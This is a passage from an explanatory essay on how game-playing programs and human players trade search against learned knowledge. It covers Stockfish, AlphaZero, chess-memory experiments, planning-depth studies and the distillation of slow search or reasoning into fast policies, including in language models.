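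The Chess Programming Wiki describes most current programs as closer to type A, with some features of type B. Shannon was therefore right that selective search helps, but it became reliable only after programmers found ways to limit the damage from wrong guesses about which moves to search.

### Neural evaluation in Stockfish

For years, neural networks were too slow to compete as evaluation functions in alpha-beta programs. Stockfish used a weighted sum of handcrafted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Version 12 introduced an *efficiently updatable neural network*. The first layer of such a network adds up contributions from the pieces on their squares, and the remaining layers are small. An ordinary move changes only a few of these contributions, so the program can subtract the old ones and add the new ones instead of recomputing the whole sum.

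Stockfish's neural evaluation slows its search. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) compares several versions of the program on an endgame from a match between AlphaZero and Stockfish 8. Stockfish 8 and 11, which have no neural evaluation, searched about 7.5 million positions per second, and Stockfish 12, which has one, searched about 4.6 million. Both older versions gave Black a slight advantage of 0.12 or 0.13 pawns, while Stockfish 14, which also has a neural evaluation, rated the position as exactly even. One position is not enough to show how much stronger the new evaluation made the program.

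Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, two leading chess engines, both combine search with a neural evaluation. Stockfish's network amortizes earlier work. According to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), it was trained on value estimates from an older Stockfish with handcrafted knowledge. Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero's design. In the paper's tournament, Stockfish 16, which the paper describes as the strongest engine at the time, reached an Elo rating of 2935 with 1.5 seconds per position, and Leela Chess Zero reached 2858 with 400 simulated lines per move. These limits are not equivalent, so the ratings don't show which engine is stronger.

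Ruoss and colleagues also ran Stockfish 16 on each legal move separately, for 50 milliseconds per move. With about 30 legal moves, this totals the same 1.5 seconds, but Stockfish's rating was only 2711. A likely reason is that a single search can use a good move to dismiss the others quickly, as alpha-beta does in the example with A, B and C.

### Positions per second

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, combines search with a neural network trained by playing against itself. The network rates positions and suggests moves, and the search follows lines that the network favours, that have scored well so far, or that the search has rarely tried. In 100 games against Stockfish 8 at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining about one position for every 875 that Stockfish did.

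| Program | Positions per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 126 million on average, 330 million at most | 480 chess chips |
| Stockfish 8, against AlphaZero | 70 million | 64 processor threads |
| Stockfish 8, in *Neural Networks for Chess* | 7.5 million | a different set-up |
| Stockfish 12, in *Neural Networks for Chess* | 4.6 million | same comparison as the line above |
| AlphaZero | 80,000 | 4 specialized AI processors |

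*A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) gives Deep Blue's search speed as 200 million positions per second. That is close to its speed in quiet positions, but it averaged about 100 million in positions full of forcing moves.

These numbers count positions, not total computation. The two figures for Stockfish 8 differ by a factor of nine, although the program is the same. AlphaZero also does much more computation per position because it runs a large neural network. Its results show that better judgement can make up for searching fewer positions, but not that it needed 875 times less computation.

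Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search suits neural networks because it averages the values of many positions, so random errors tend to cancel out. Minimax instead passes a single extreme value up the search tree. If 100 positions are exactly even and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one pawn, the average will typically be off by about 0.1 pawns, but the highest estimate will be about 2.5 pawns too high. Stockfish later succeeded using alpha-beta search with a neural evaluation, so this problem does not rule out combining the two.

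### Curves of equal strength

The tradeoff can be drawn on a graph with search on one axis and knowledge on the other, where a curve connects all combinations that play equally well. For perfect play, one end of the curve is a perfect evaluation function with a search of a single move. Nim, in which players remove matches from piles, has such a function. A player writes the size of each pile in binary and checks whether every column contains an even number of ones. If so, the player about to move is losing. The other end of the curve is a program that recognizes only finished games and must search everything, which for chess means Shannon's 10¹²⁰ lines.

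Between these ends, the slope of the curve shows how much search a given gain in knowledge can replace. Stockfish 12 was about 39% slower than its predecessor but had a better evaluation. This trade was worthwhile if the new evaluation added more strength than the lost search had provided.

*Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) proposed a revised version of this graph and supported it with experiments in chess, Othello and checkers. Earlier chess results seemed to contradict the revised graph, because playing strength appeared to rise by a constant amount with each extra ply. The paper attributes this pattern to peculiarities of chess and of chess programs. In Othello and checkers, each extra ply helps less than the one before. If search has diminishing returns, knowledge becomes relatively more valuable as computers get faster.

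### Trading training for search in Hex

Search and learned knowledge can both be measured by the amount of computation they require. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured both this way in AlphaZero-style programs for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved copies at different stages of training. On the 9 × 9 board, he then let the saved networks search between 1 and 512 positions to vary the *test-time compute*, the computation a program uses to choose a move. He compared the combinations of training and search that reached the same Elo rating.

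For each tenfold increase in training compute, a program could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. This trade-off holds until the search is down to a single position. Curves of equal strength are roughly straight lines on logarithmic scales, and doubling the training compute cuts the search needed by a factor of about 2.3.

Whether it is worth training a program more so that it can search less depends on how often it will play. Suppose training takes 1,000 units of computation and each move then takes 15 units of search. Ten times as much training uses another 9,000 units and reduces the search to 1 unit per move. This saves 14 units per move, so the total saving exceeds the additional training after 643 moves. The additional training therefore reduces total computation for a program that plays millions of games, but not for one that plays only a few.

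Jones had expected search at test time to need much less compute than training and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions that might arise.

The rate of 10 to 15 comes from one simple game, Hex, on a board small enough for the best programs to play perfectly after about three hours of training on a single graphics card. Other games may have different rates. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that playing strength grew much more slowly with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago than in Jones's data for Hex. If search is as useful in those games as in Hex, additional training would replace less search.

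## How human chess players choose moves

Human players examine far fewer positions than any of these programs. Players who thought aloud for psychologists typically mentioned a few dozen positions in about ten minutes. Since the 1940s, psychologists have debated whether strong players owe their skill mainly to memorized patterns or to better search.

### De Groot's think-aloud studies

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players, from amateurs to world champions, an unfamiliar position and asked them to think aloud as they chose a move. The best players noticed the good moves much sooner than the others, though they did not consider many more moves or look noticeably further ahead. De Groot judged that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

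Players could have a quick answer and still keep searching. According to ChessBase's *The geometry of expertise*, the champion Alexander Alekhine remarked nine minutes into a problem that he would play a certain capture if he were short of time.

Players can only report thoughts they are aware of, and they may recognize patterns too quickly to notice doing so. Researchers therefore also tested what players remember.

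### Recall of real and scrambled positions

De Groot's masters could look at a position for five seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. The positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. Some were taken partway through an exchange of pieces, so Chase and Simon added calmer positions from a puzzle book.

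| After one five-second look | Master | Amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces placed correctly, middle-game positions | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Share placed correctly, puzzle positions | 81% | 49% | 33% |
| Groups of pieces recalled, middle-game positions | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Pieces in the first group recalled | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

When Chase and Simon scrambled the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master therefore did not have a better memory in general. Later experiments found that stronger players remember slightly more even of random positions, perhaps because a few of the many patterns they know appear there by chance.

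Chase and Simon proposed that the master remembered positions in *chunks*, familiar groups of pieces recalled as single units. They used the pauses between placing pieces to identify the boundaries between chunks. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other were often adjacent, defended each other, or shared a colour and type. After longer pauses, the next piece was related to the last one little more often than by chance. Over three quarters of the master's chunks fell into three common kinds, including pawn chains and the pieces around a castled king.

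Chase and Simon's master recalled larger chunks than their beginner, and also more of them. If short-term memory holds about seven items for everyone, only the size of the chunks should have differed. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might link chunks into larger structures, or fill gaps by knowing where pieces usually stand. With only three players, they could not tell which explanation was right.

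### From chunks to templates

Part of the problem was that players picked up real pieces, so a chunk could not seem larger than what one hand could hold. When Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon repeated the experiment on a computer, in *Expert Chess Memory*, masters' chunks were much larger, averaging up to 17 pieces.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in Chess Memory*, also asked players to remember up to five positions, each shown for five seconds. Seven chunks of five pieces make 35 pieces, enough for one position but not for several. The share of pieces players recalled fell with each added board, but experts still remembered more than the chunking theory allowed. Other experiments had found that a distracting task between seeing a position and rebuilding it does little harm to recall. This suggests that players store part of the position in long-term memory, although the theory assumed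 that learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds.

Gobet and Simon therefore proposed that chunks grow into *templates* when a player meets them often. A template has a fixed core, such as the pawn structure of a common opening, and slots for details that vary, such as the square of a bishop. The core is already in long-term memory, so the player only has to fill in the slots, which is fast.

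### How a pattern suggests a move

Remembering a position is not the same as choosing a move. In the chunking theory, each pattern is linked to moves that are often good when it appears. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, mention the example of an isolated pawn, which has no pawns of its own colour on the neighbouring files. A player might use this pattern as follows:

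1. The player recognizes that the opponent has an isolated pawn.
2. The pattern suggests placing a knight directly in front of it, where the knight blocks the pawn and no enemy pawn can attack it.
3. The player imagines the knight on that square and recognizes patterns in the resulting position. These suggest replies for the opponent.
4. The player continues in this way until an imagined position looks clearly good or bad.

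If a player's pattern recognition narrows the choice to two moves in every position, a search of four plies covers 16 lines. With 30 legal moves in every position, a full search to the same depth would cover 810,000. Pattern recognition acts as a fast policy within a slower search, much as AlphaZero's network suggests moves for its search to examine.

This requires a large store of patterns. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin used a computer simulation of recall to estimate that an expert knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks.

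### Holding's case for search

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought this theory gave search too small a role. He proposed that players choose moves by searching and evaluating, guided by general knowledge instead of particular chunks. He objected that most of the chunks in the recall experiments consisted of pawns, which suggest few moves. Gobet and Simon replied that pawn structures also indicate where the other pieces belong, as in the knight example.

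Holding and a colleague, R. I. Reynolds, supported his view with an experiment on random positions. Skill did not predict how well players remembered these positions, but it did predict how well they searched for the best move. Stronger players seemed to search better even without familiar patterns to recognize. Gobet and Simon answered that familiar patterns can appear a few moves into the search, so a memory test on the starting position does not measure everything that recognition contributes. This is a fair point, but it makes their theory harder to refute, because recognition at some imagined position could explain almost any successful search.

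They also pointed out that Holding never explained how a player finds a good goal quickly or decides which lines to search. They rejected his claim that the chunking theory leaves out search, since Chase and Simon had described the master as searching ahead and recognizing new patterns at each step.

### Do stronger players search deeper?

Later think-aloud studies produced different results depending on the positions used. In *Chess Players’ Thinking Revisited*, Gobet repeated de Groot's experiment with 48 Swiss players, who had up to 30 minutes per problem, according to *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess*. The stronger players chose better moves and searched somewhat deeper, but they did not examine more positions in total. *Expertise in complex decision making* (Connors, Burns and Campitelli, 2011) tested 22 players on two positions. Grandmasters and international masters, who hold the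 two highest titles in chess, searched faster than the weaker players, but the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

The difference was larger in harder positions. Campitelli and Gobet found in *Adaptive expert decision making* (2004) that stronger players searched much deeper and faster and considered more positions. For strong masters, some of these figures were ten times as high as in earlier studies. If players in those studies considered a few dozen positions, ten times as many would be a few hundred, which Deep Blue could examine in a few millionths of a second.

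Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić (2025), in *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, conclude that de Groot most likely missed the difference in search depth between stronger and weaker players because he relied on a single, fairly simple position. They mention a study in which a grandmaster looked up to 40 plies ahead. Experts apparently search deeply only when a position requires it, so a shallow search on an easy problem is weak evidence of how deeply a player can search.

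### What fast games reveal

If strong players mainly rely on recognition, they should keep most of their advantage when they have little time to search. Burns (2004) tested this in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, using results from *blitz* tournaments in which each player had five minutes for the whole game, or 7.5 seconds per move over 40 moves. Performance in blitz accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings (a correlation of 0.9).

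This shows that whatever makes people good at slow chess also makes them good at blitz, but not that this ability is recognition. Seven seconds is enough for some search, and Connors and colleagues found that the best players search faster. If players who are good at recognition also tend to be good at search, blitz results would predict slow results even if search decided most slow games.

In *The Effects of Time Pressure on Chess Skill*, van Harreveld and colleagues (2007) analyzed games from an online chess server and from world championship matches. The less time players had, the less their difference in skill predicted the result. They concluded that slow processes such as search are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. Burns had also found that blitz narrows the performance gap between players, but in his data the effect was smaller among stronger players.

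Their result has another possible explanation. Hurried players make more careless mistakes and sometimes run out of time in winning positions. Both make game outcomes less predictable, even if the better player's advantage comes entirely from recognition.

Chabris and Hearst (2003), in *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*, compared games that the same 23 grandmasters played at different speeds, using a chess program to find blunders rather than relying on who won. The grandmasters made more and larger blunders in rapid games than in slow ones, so even the best players benefit from more time. But the study included no weaker players, so it cannot show how much of a grandmaster's advantage over them comes from search. Grandmasters could also use the extra time to recognize patterns in more imagined positions, as the chunking theory predicts.

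In the same study, the grandmasters blundered no more in rapid blindfold games, played without seeing the board, than in ordinary rapid games. They could evidently keep track of a changing position in their heads, as deep search requires.

### Measuring planning depth in a simpler game

Chess is too complicated for a model of a player's search to predict that player's moves well. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, too many for people to memorize.

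The model of a player combines a quick evaluation, which is a weighted count of patterns on the board, with a *best-first* search. The search repeatedly extends the line that currently looks best for both sides. In one illustration, Black has two moves with values of 2.3 and 1.8. The search extends the first and finds a White reply that lowers its value to 0.3. The second move now looks better, so the search extends it next. To make its play more human-like, the model also drops moves that look bad, adds random noise to its evaluations and sometimes overlooks a pattern.

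Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to each of 40 players and correctly predicted 41% of the moves held out from fitting. A random guess among the empty squares would be right a few percent of the time. Removing the search, the pattern-based evaluation or the lapses of attention made the model's predictions worse. The squares in its search also partly matched where people looked (correlation 0.54).

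In a second experiment, 30 people practised against computer opponents over five sessions. *Planning depth*, the length of the best line in the fitted model's search, grew from about five moves to about six, counting both players' moves. The participants gained about 90 Elo points. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of these points and fewer lapses of attention for 46. The evaluation did not improve, possibly because the players understood from the start which patterns mattered.

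The same increase in depth appeared among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game, each of whom had played at least 100 games. Their evaluation also improved, but it had started out worse than in the other data set. Slower play did not explain the extra depth in either data set.

The estimates of planning depth are less certain than the finding that depth increases with practice. Participants said they planned fewer moves ahead than the model's estimates, and other studies had also found lower numbers. The model often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing, whereas people tend to stop. Adding a rule that ended the search earlier lowered the estimates, but they still increased with practice.

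Deeper planning does not guarantee better play. When van Opheusden and colleagues gave 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, planning depth rose by about half a move from the shortest limit to the longest, but playing strength did not improve. According to their model, players with more time also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit of planning deeper.

Stronger players in the practice experiment were better at reconstructing the patterns that the model uses to evaluate positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that perceiving these patterns more clearly lets a player evaluate more positions in the same time, and therefore search deeper. If so, pattern recognition and search depth are compatible explanations of skill, because practice deepens search by improving pattern recognition.

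### The first game

All of these players had some experience. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied people who had none. They designed 121 "several in a row" games with different boards and rules. In one experiment, 302 people played some of these games against each other, playing each game only once.

Collins and colleagues compared the moves with three models. The "Intuitive Gamer" looks one move ahead. The "Expert Gamer", based on the model for four-in-a-row, looks about five moves ahead and evaluates positions in a more sophisticated way. The third chooses moves at random.

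For each legal move, the Intuitive Gamer computes:

value = 2^(own line) + 2^(blocked line) + 2^(centrality)

The own-line term is the number of adjacent pieces in the line that the move creates, plus 1 if the move wins the game. The blocked-line term is the number of adjacent pieces the opponent would have had in a line by moving there, minus 0.5 unless that line would have won. Centrality ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher near the middle of the board. In a game that requires four in a row, making three earns 8 points and completing four earns 32, while stopping the opponent from making three earns 5.7 and stopping four earns 16. The model usually picks a high-value move but sometimes a lower one. It can block a threat without simulating the opponent's reply, because the blocked-line term already covers it.

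Across 9,892 moves, the Intuitive Gamer assigned the moves people chose about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert Gamer did, and about twice the probability that random choice did (both as geometric averages). It predicted people's moves best of the three in 37 of 41 games. The exceptions included tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and some games in which completing a line loses. Late in a game, when few moves were left, versions that looked further ahead predicted moves about equally well.

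People seem to think in a similar way before they have played a game. Another 238 participants read the rules of some of the games and judged how likely the first player was to win or draw. Simulated games between two Intuitive Gamers explained 81% of the variation in these judgements across games, compared with 65% for the Expert Gamer. About six simulated games per judgement matched people's answers best.

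The comparison measures planning depth only indirectly. The Expert Gamer chose moves with a fixed level of randomness, so it could have matched people's moves less well simply because it put too much probability on its top-rated moves. That explanation is less likely because the Intuitive Gamer still matched them better in most games when Collins and colleagues let the randomness vary. But unlike the four-in-a-row model, the Expert Gamer was not fitted to each person's depth and lapses. The estimates of one move for newcomers and five for people in their first practice session therefore come from different methods, and the difference between them does not show how fast planning depth grows.

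### When a familiar move hides a better one

A player who searches only the moves that patterns suggest can miss a better one. Pertti Saariluoma found in 1990 that players tend to choose a well-known way to checkmate even when a shorter but unusual one exists. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung effect*, from the German word for a mental set.

In two 2008 papers, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet studied how a familiar solution can keep chess players from finding a better one. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, they gave players positions with both a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. Many experts found only the familiar solution. Similar players could find the better solution when a small change to the position made the familiar one impossible, so the better solution was not simply too difficult for them. The presence of the familiar solution reduced experts'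 performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. The strongest players were the least affected.

In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, the same researchers recorded players' eye movements. After finding the familiar solution, players said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the first solution. The familiar pattern had affected where they looked as well as which move they thought of first.

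The researchers chose these positions because the familiar move was inferior, so the experiments show how recognition can mislead a player but not how often this happens in ordinary games, where the familiar move is usually good.

### Comparison with Shannon's type B

Expert players, like Shannon's type B program, search few lines but follow them deeply. A grandmaster who looks 40 plies ahead must ignore nearly all the alternatives. Experts also seem to prefer judging quiet positions, as Shannon recommended. The master in Chase and Simon's study complained that he could not get the "sense" of a position in the middle of an exchange.

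Shannon's formula for filtering moves favours forceful ones, while the patterns a player recognizes can also suggest a quiet move, such as placing a knight in front of an isolated pawn. These patterns improve with experience. People also adjust their effort to the position more freely than Shannon's limit of about ten moves would allow, and they overlook things that a program would always count.

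Human players also find it harder to correct their mistakes than a modern engine does, because the engine can return to a move it first misjudged. In the eye-movement study, players tried to return to the alternatives but kept examining their first idea, so thinking longer did not help them reassess the position independently of that idea.

Newcomers are closer to Shannon's type A. The Intuitive Gamer evaluates every legal move to a depth of one ply. Together with the growth in planning depth, this suggests that people begin with a broad, shallow search and learn to make it narrower and deeper. But Collins and colleagues studied only first games, and the longest records that van Opheusden and colleagues analysed covered 100 games per player, far less practice than a chess master has had.

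## Training a fast policy on the results of slow search

A search can show that a tempting move is bad, but a program that discards the result has to search again when a similar position comes up. *Distillation* avoids this repeated search by training a fast policy to reproduce the results of a slower process. AlphaZero repeatedly distils its own searches, while some later chess networks copy an existing engine. People and animals may do something similar when they practise or rest.

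### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero starts with the rules of the game and a neural network with random weights. For each position s, the network outputs a *prior* probability P(s, a) for every move a, and a value v that estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Training repeats the following steps:

1. AlphaZero runs a series of *simulations* from the current position. Each one follows the moves with the highest scores until it reaches a position that is not yet in the search tree.
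2. The network evaluates the new position. AlphaZero includes this value in the average for each move on the path, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves, and adds one to each move's visit count.
3. After the last simulation, AlphaZero chooses a move at random in proportion to the visit counts. It plays both sides this way until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its priors move towards the share of visits each move received, and its values towards the final result of the game.
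5. The updated network guides the searches in the next games.

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, write the score that selects moves in step 1 as:

score(a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value the search has found for the move so far, N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried the move, N(s) is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often. The search therefore depends most on priors at the beginning and more on values later.

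Step 4 minimizes this loss, where z is the result of the game and π(a) is the share of visits for move a:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log P(s, a) + a penalty for large weights

Silver and colleagues trained the chess version in nine hours on 44 million games of self-play, with 800 simulations per move. They used 5,000 specialized processors to play the games and 64 to train the network.

### A worked update

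Suppose a position has three legal moves and AlphaZero runs 400 simulations.

| Move | Prior | Average value | Visits | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 280 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.13 | 20 | 0.05 |

Each move's target is its number of visits divided by 400. If c is 1, the bonuses at the end of the search are 0.12, 0.02 and 0.10, so all three scores are about 0.22. Scores typically end up close together because each visit lowers a move's bonus until another move has the highest score.

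The network gave A the highest prior, but the search found that B was better. A small training step might change the priors to 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10. If the network eventually matched the targets and the average values stayed the same, the next search would spend about 89% of its visits on B. It could then examine what follows B in more detail instead of rediscovering that B is better than A. Training would also change the priors in similar positions, because the network uses the same weights for all positions.

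The targets still partly reflect the old priors. C has a higher average value than A but only a fifth as many visits. Grill and colleagues showed that the visit shares approximate the policy y that maximizes:

Σ Q(s, a) · y(a) − λ · KL( P ‖ y )

The second term penalizes policies that differ from the prior. Its weight λ shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of simulations, so longer searches depend less on the prior. With 40,000 simulations and the same average values, B would receive about 96% of the visits.

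Short searches can produce poor targets. A good move that the search never tries gets no visits, so training lowers its prior further. AlphaZero reduces this risk by adding random noise to the priors at the start of each search. Grill and colleagues instead computed the ideal policy directly from the search's value estimates, and their version performed better, especially with few simulations.

The search also needs reasonably accurate values to improve on the priors, as *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out. These values are slow to learn because all positions in a game share one result. If AlphaZero plays well for 40 moves and then loses to a blunder, even the good early positions get a target of −1.

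### Expert iteration and the role of planning

Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber used a similar loop for Hex in 2017 and named it *expert iteration*. The search is the expert, and the network is an apprentice that learns to imitate it. The improved network then guides the search and improves it too, so the network can keep improving in a way it couldn't with a fixed expert.

In this loop, search provides the training targets, and because it chooses the moves, it also determines which positions the network learns from. After training, search can still improve the network's choices. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated these contributions in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the environment. They tested it on eight tasks, including video games, simulated robots, 9 × 9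 Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (one step of lookahead to compute targets) | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

On this scale, 0% is the score of a random policy and 100% is the score of the full program. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that planning is most useful during learning, both for computing targets and for reaching informative situations. In many tasks shallow planning was enough, and even in Go, two steps of planning worked surprisingly well. But search helps a trained chess program much more, so a median over eight tasks is a poor estimate of its benefit there.

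### Copying Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues tested how much of a chess engine's search a network can learn. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion labels, each an estimated chance of winning, and would have taken about 24 years without parallel processing. A lead of one pawn corresponds to about a 59% chance of winning, and three pawns to about 75%.

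They used these labels to train transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with up to 270 million parameters. The network receives a position and one legal move, and predicts the chance of winning after that move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It does not generate sequences of future moves.

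The largest network solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with 400 simulations (95.6%). It could not have memorized most of the answers, since only 1.3% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data.

In fast games on Lichess, the network reached an Elo rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: people often resign lost positions where a program would play on, the ratings of humans and programs on the site may not be comparable, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) argues that the evidence does not justify calling such networks grandmasters, because website ratings run higher than those from ordinary tournaments and nobody has tested the networks in slow games.

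Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs. They set the rating scale so that the network was again rated 2299, so this figure does not independently confirm the Lichess result. Stockfish with the teacher's settings was rated 2711, which is 412 points higher, so the network should score about 9% of the points against its teacher.

AlphaZero was rated 1777 when it played the move with the highest prior, 1992 when it played the move leading to the position its value network rated best, and 2470 when it searched with 400 simulations. Its network was much smaller than the transformer and was trained to guide a search, so these ratings do not show that copying Stockfish is a better training method than self-play.

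The transformer also relied on search in some positions. When it predicted a winning chance above 99% for all of its top five moves, the program used Stockfish to choose among them.

### Newer chess networks

Networks that play without search have improved since 2024. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer designed around the geometry of the chessboard and trained on games in which Leela Chess Zero had searched 600 positions per move. The transformer reached a rating of 2374 in a tournament in which the 2024 network's rating was again fixed at 2299. It ran only once per move and used about one-fiftieth as much computation as the 2024 network. Its rating rose to 2466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move.

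Search is still useful with better networks. The new network also added more than 100 Elo points to Leela's strength with search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish and Leela, which both search, were rated 3652 and 3444 on a widely used list in April 2026.

Other projects have measured how much search adds to a single network. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues trained a language-model-style network on written records of positions and moves (*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, 2024). Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues trained a network on some of the positions labelled by Ruoss and colleagues, and combined it with a search that keeps three lines at each step (*Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation*, 2025). *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) used AlphaZero-style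 training on a limited budget, and *CHSM8* (2026) tested a separate program called ChessLFM.

| Program | Rating with little or no search | Rating with more search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, tested by Ruoss and colleagues | 1777 (priors only) | 2470 (400 simulations) | 693 |
| Leela, tested by Ruoss and colleagues | 2292 (priors only) | 2858 (400 simulations) | 566 |
| Schultz and colleagues | 2923 (no search) | 3209 (2,000 simulations) | 286 |
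| Hamara and colleagues | 2115 (two plies) | 2593 (six plies) | 478 |
| *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* | 1658 (priors only) | 3251 (100,000 simulations) | 1,593 |
| ChessLFM, tested by *CHSM8* | 1687 (no search) | 2001 (about 30 times as long per move) | 314 |

Every program gained from more search, but with diminishing returns. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points of the total gain of 1,593.

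The ratings in different rows come from different groups of opponents, so only the gains within a row are meaningful. Schultz and colleagues rated the 2024 transformer at 2926, *CHSM8* rated it at 2505, and the original study gave it two ratings, 2895 and 2299. Even ratings on the same scale can mislead. In *CHSM8*, ChessLFM with search had a higher rating against Stockfish than two of the project's own networks, but lost to both in direct matches.

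### Reasoning traces in language models

A language model can learn from slow reasoning either to write out the steps or to give the final answer directly. Only answering directly makes its later answers fast to compute.

Schultz and colleagues trained their network to write out a search. They turned minimax trees with Stockfish's evaluations into text and continued training on a mixture of these trees and ordinary examples. The network could then list candidate moves, predict the resulting positions, evaluate them and work back through the tree to choose a move, without a separate search program. In one example, the only winning move was a capture. The network first rated another move highest, but found the capture after writing out the three best lines. It played better with larger trees. The network had learned how to search, but it still had to search for each move.

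Models can also learn from their own reasoning. In the STaR method, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model writes solutions to problems with known answers, trains on the solutions that reached the correct answer, and repeats the process. This resembles expert iteration, but checking solutions against known answers replaces the search. However, a solution that reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning can still become a training example.

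In 2025 DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by its reasoning model R1. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this worked better than direct training with reinforcement learning. The smaller models still wrote out long solutions, so this kind of distillation transfers an ability to a smaller model without removing the slow steps.

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), researchers at Meta had a model solve problems with several slow methods, then trained it to produce only the final answers, without the intermediate steps. This preserved much of the slow methods' benefit on some tasks, but not on mathematical word problems that required step-by-step reasoning. One likely reason is that a model has only a fixed number of layers to compute each token, while written steps let it use intermediate results.

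### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In a study first released in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn from AlphaZero's searches. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity, which they called concepts, that distinguished lines of play the search preferred from clearly worse ones. To check whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then measured whether that version played better in other positions of the same kind. They also removed concepts that seemed to be common in human games.

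Four grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before. Since the study was small, some of this improvement may have come from practice with unusual puzzles. The result suggests that even grandmasters can learn from another system's searches. It does not show that they can use the concepts in their own games.

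### Practice as a store of answers

People often become fast at a task after solving the same problems many times. Gordon Logan's *instance theory of automatization*, published in 1988, attributes this to a growing store of remembered answers. Each time a person solves a problem, they form a new memory of the problem and its answer. When the problem comes up again, the person starts to work it out while memory searches for the answer, and whichever process finishes first determines the response.

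Suppose working out an answer always takes two seconds, and retrieving each stored copy takes an exponentially distributed time that averages four seconds. The average response takes 1.57 seconds with one copy, 0.86 seconds with four, and 0.25 seconds with sixteen. Neither the calculation nor the retrieval of any single copy gets faster, but with more copies, at least one is more likely to arrive early.

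Logan tested the theory with alphabet arithmetic, in which people judge whether statements such as "B + 3 = E" are true. At first, each step through the alphabet adds about half a second to the response time. In a later experiment with Stuart Klapp, this delay almost disappeared after twelve sessions of practice but returned when the problems used new letters. Participants had apparently memorized answers without becoming much faster at counting. A neural network, by contrast, can apply what it has learned to similar positions, although its answers there may be wrong.

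### Replay during rest

The brain could also improve its fast responses between decisions, as the maze animal did when it rehearsed the left turn in its sleep. In reinforcement learning, *Dyna* methods update stored values with simulated experience in this way.

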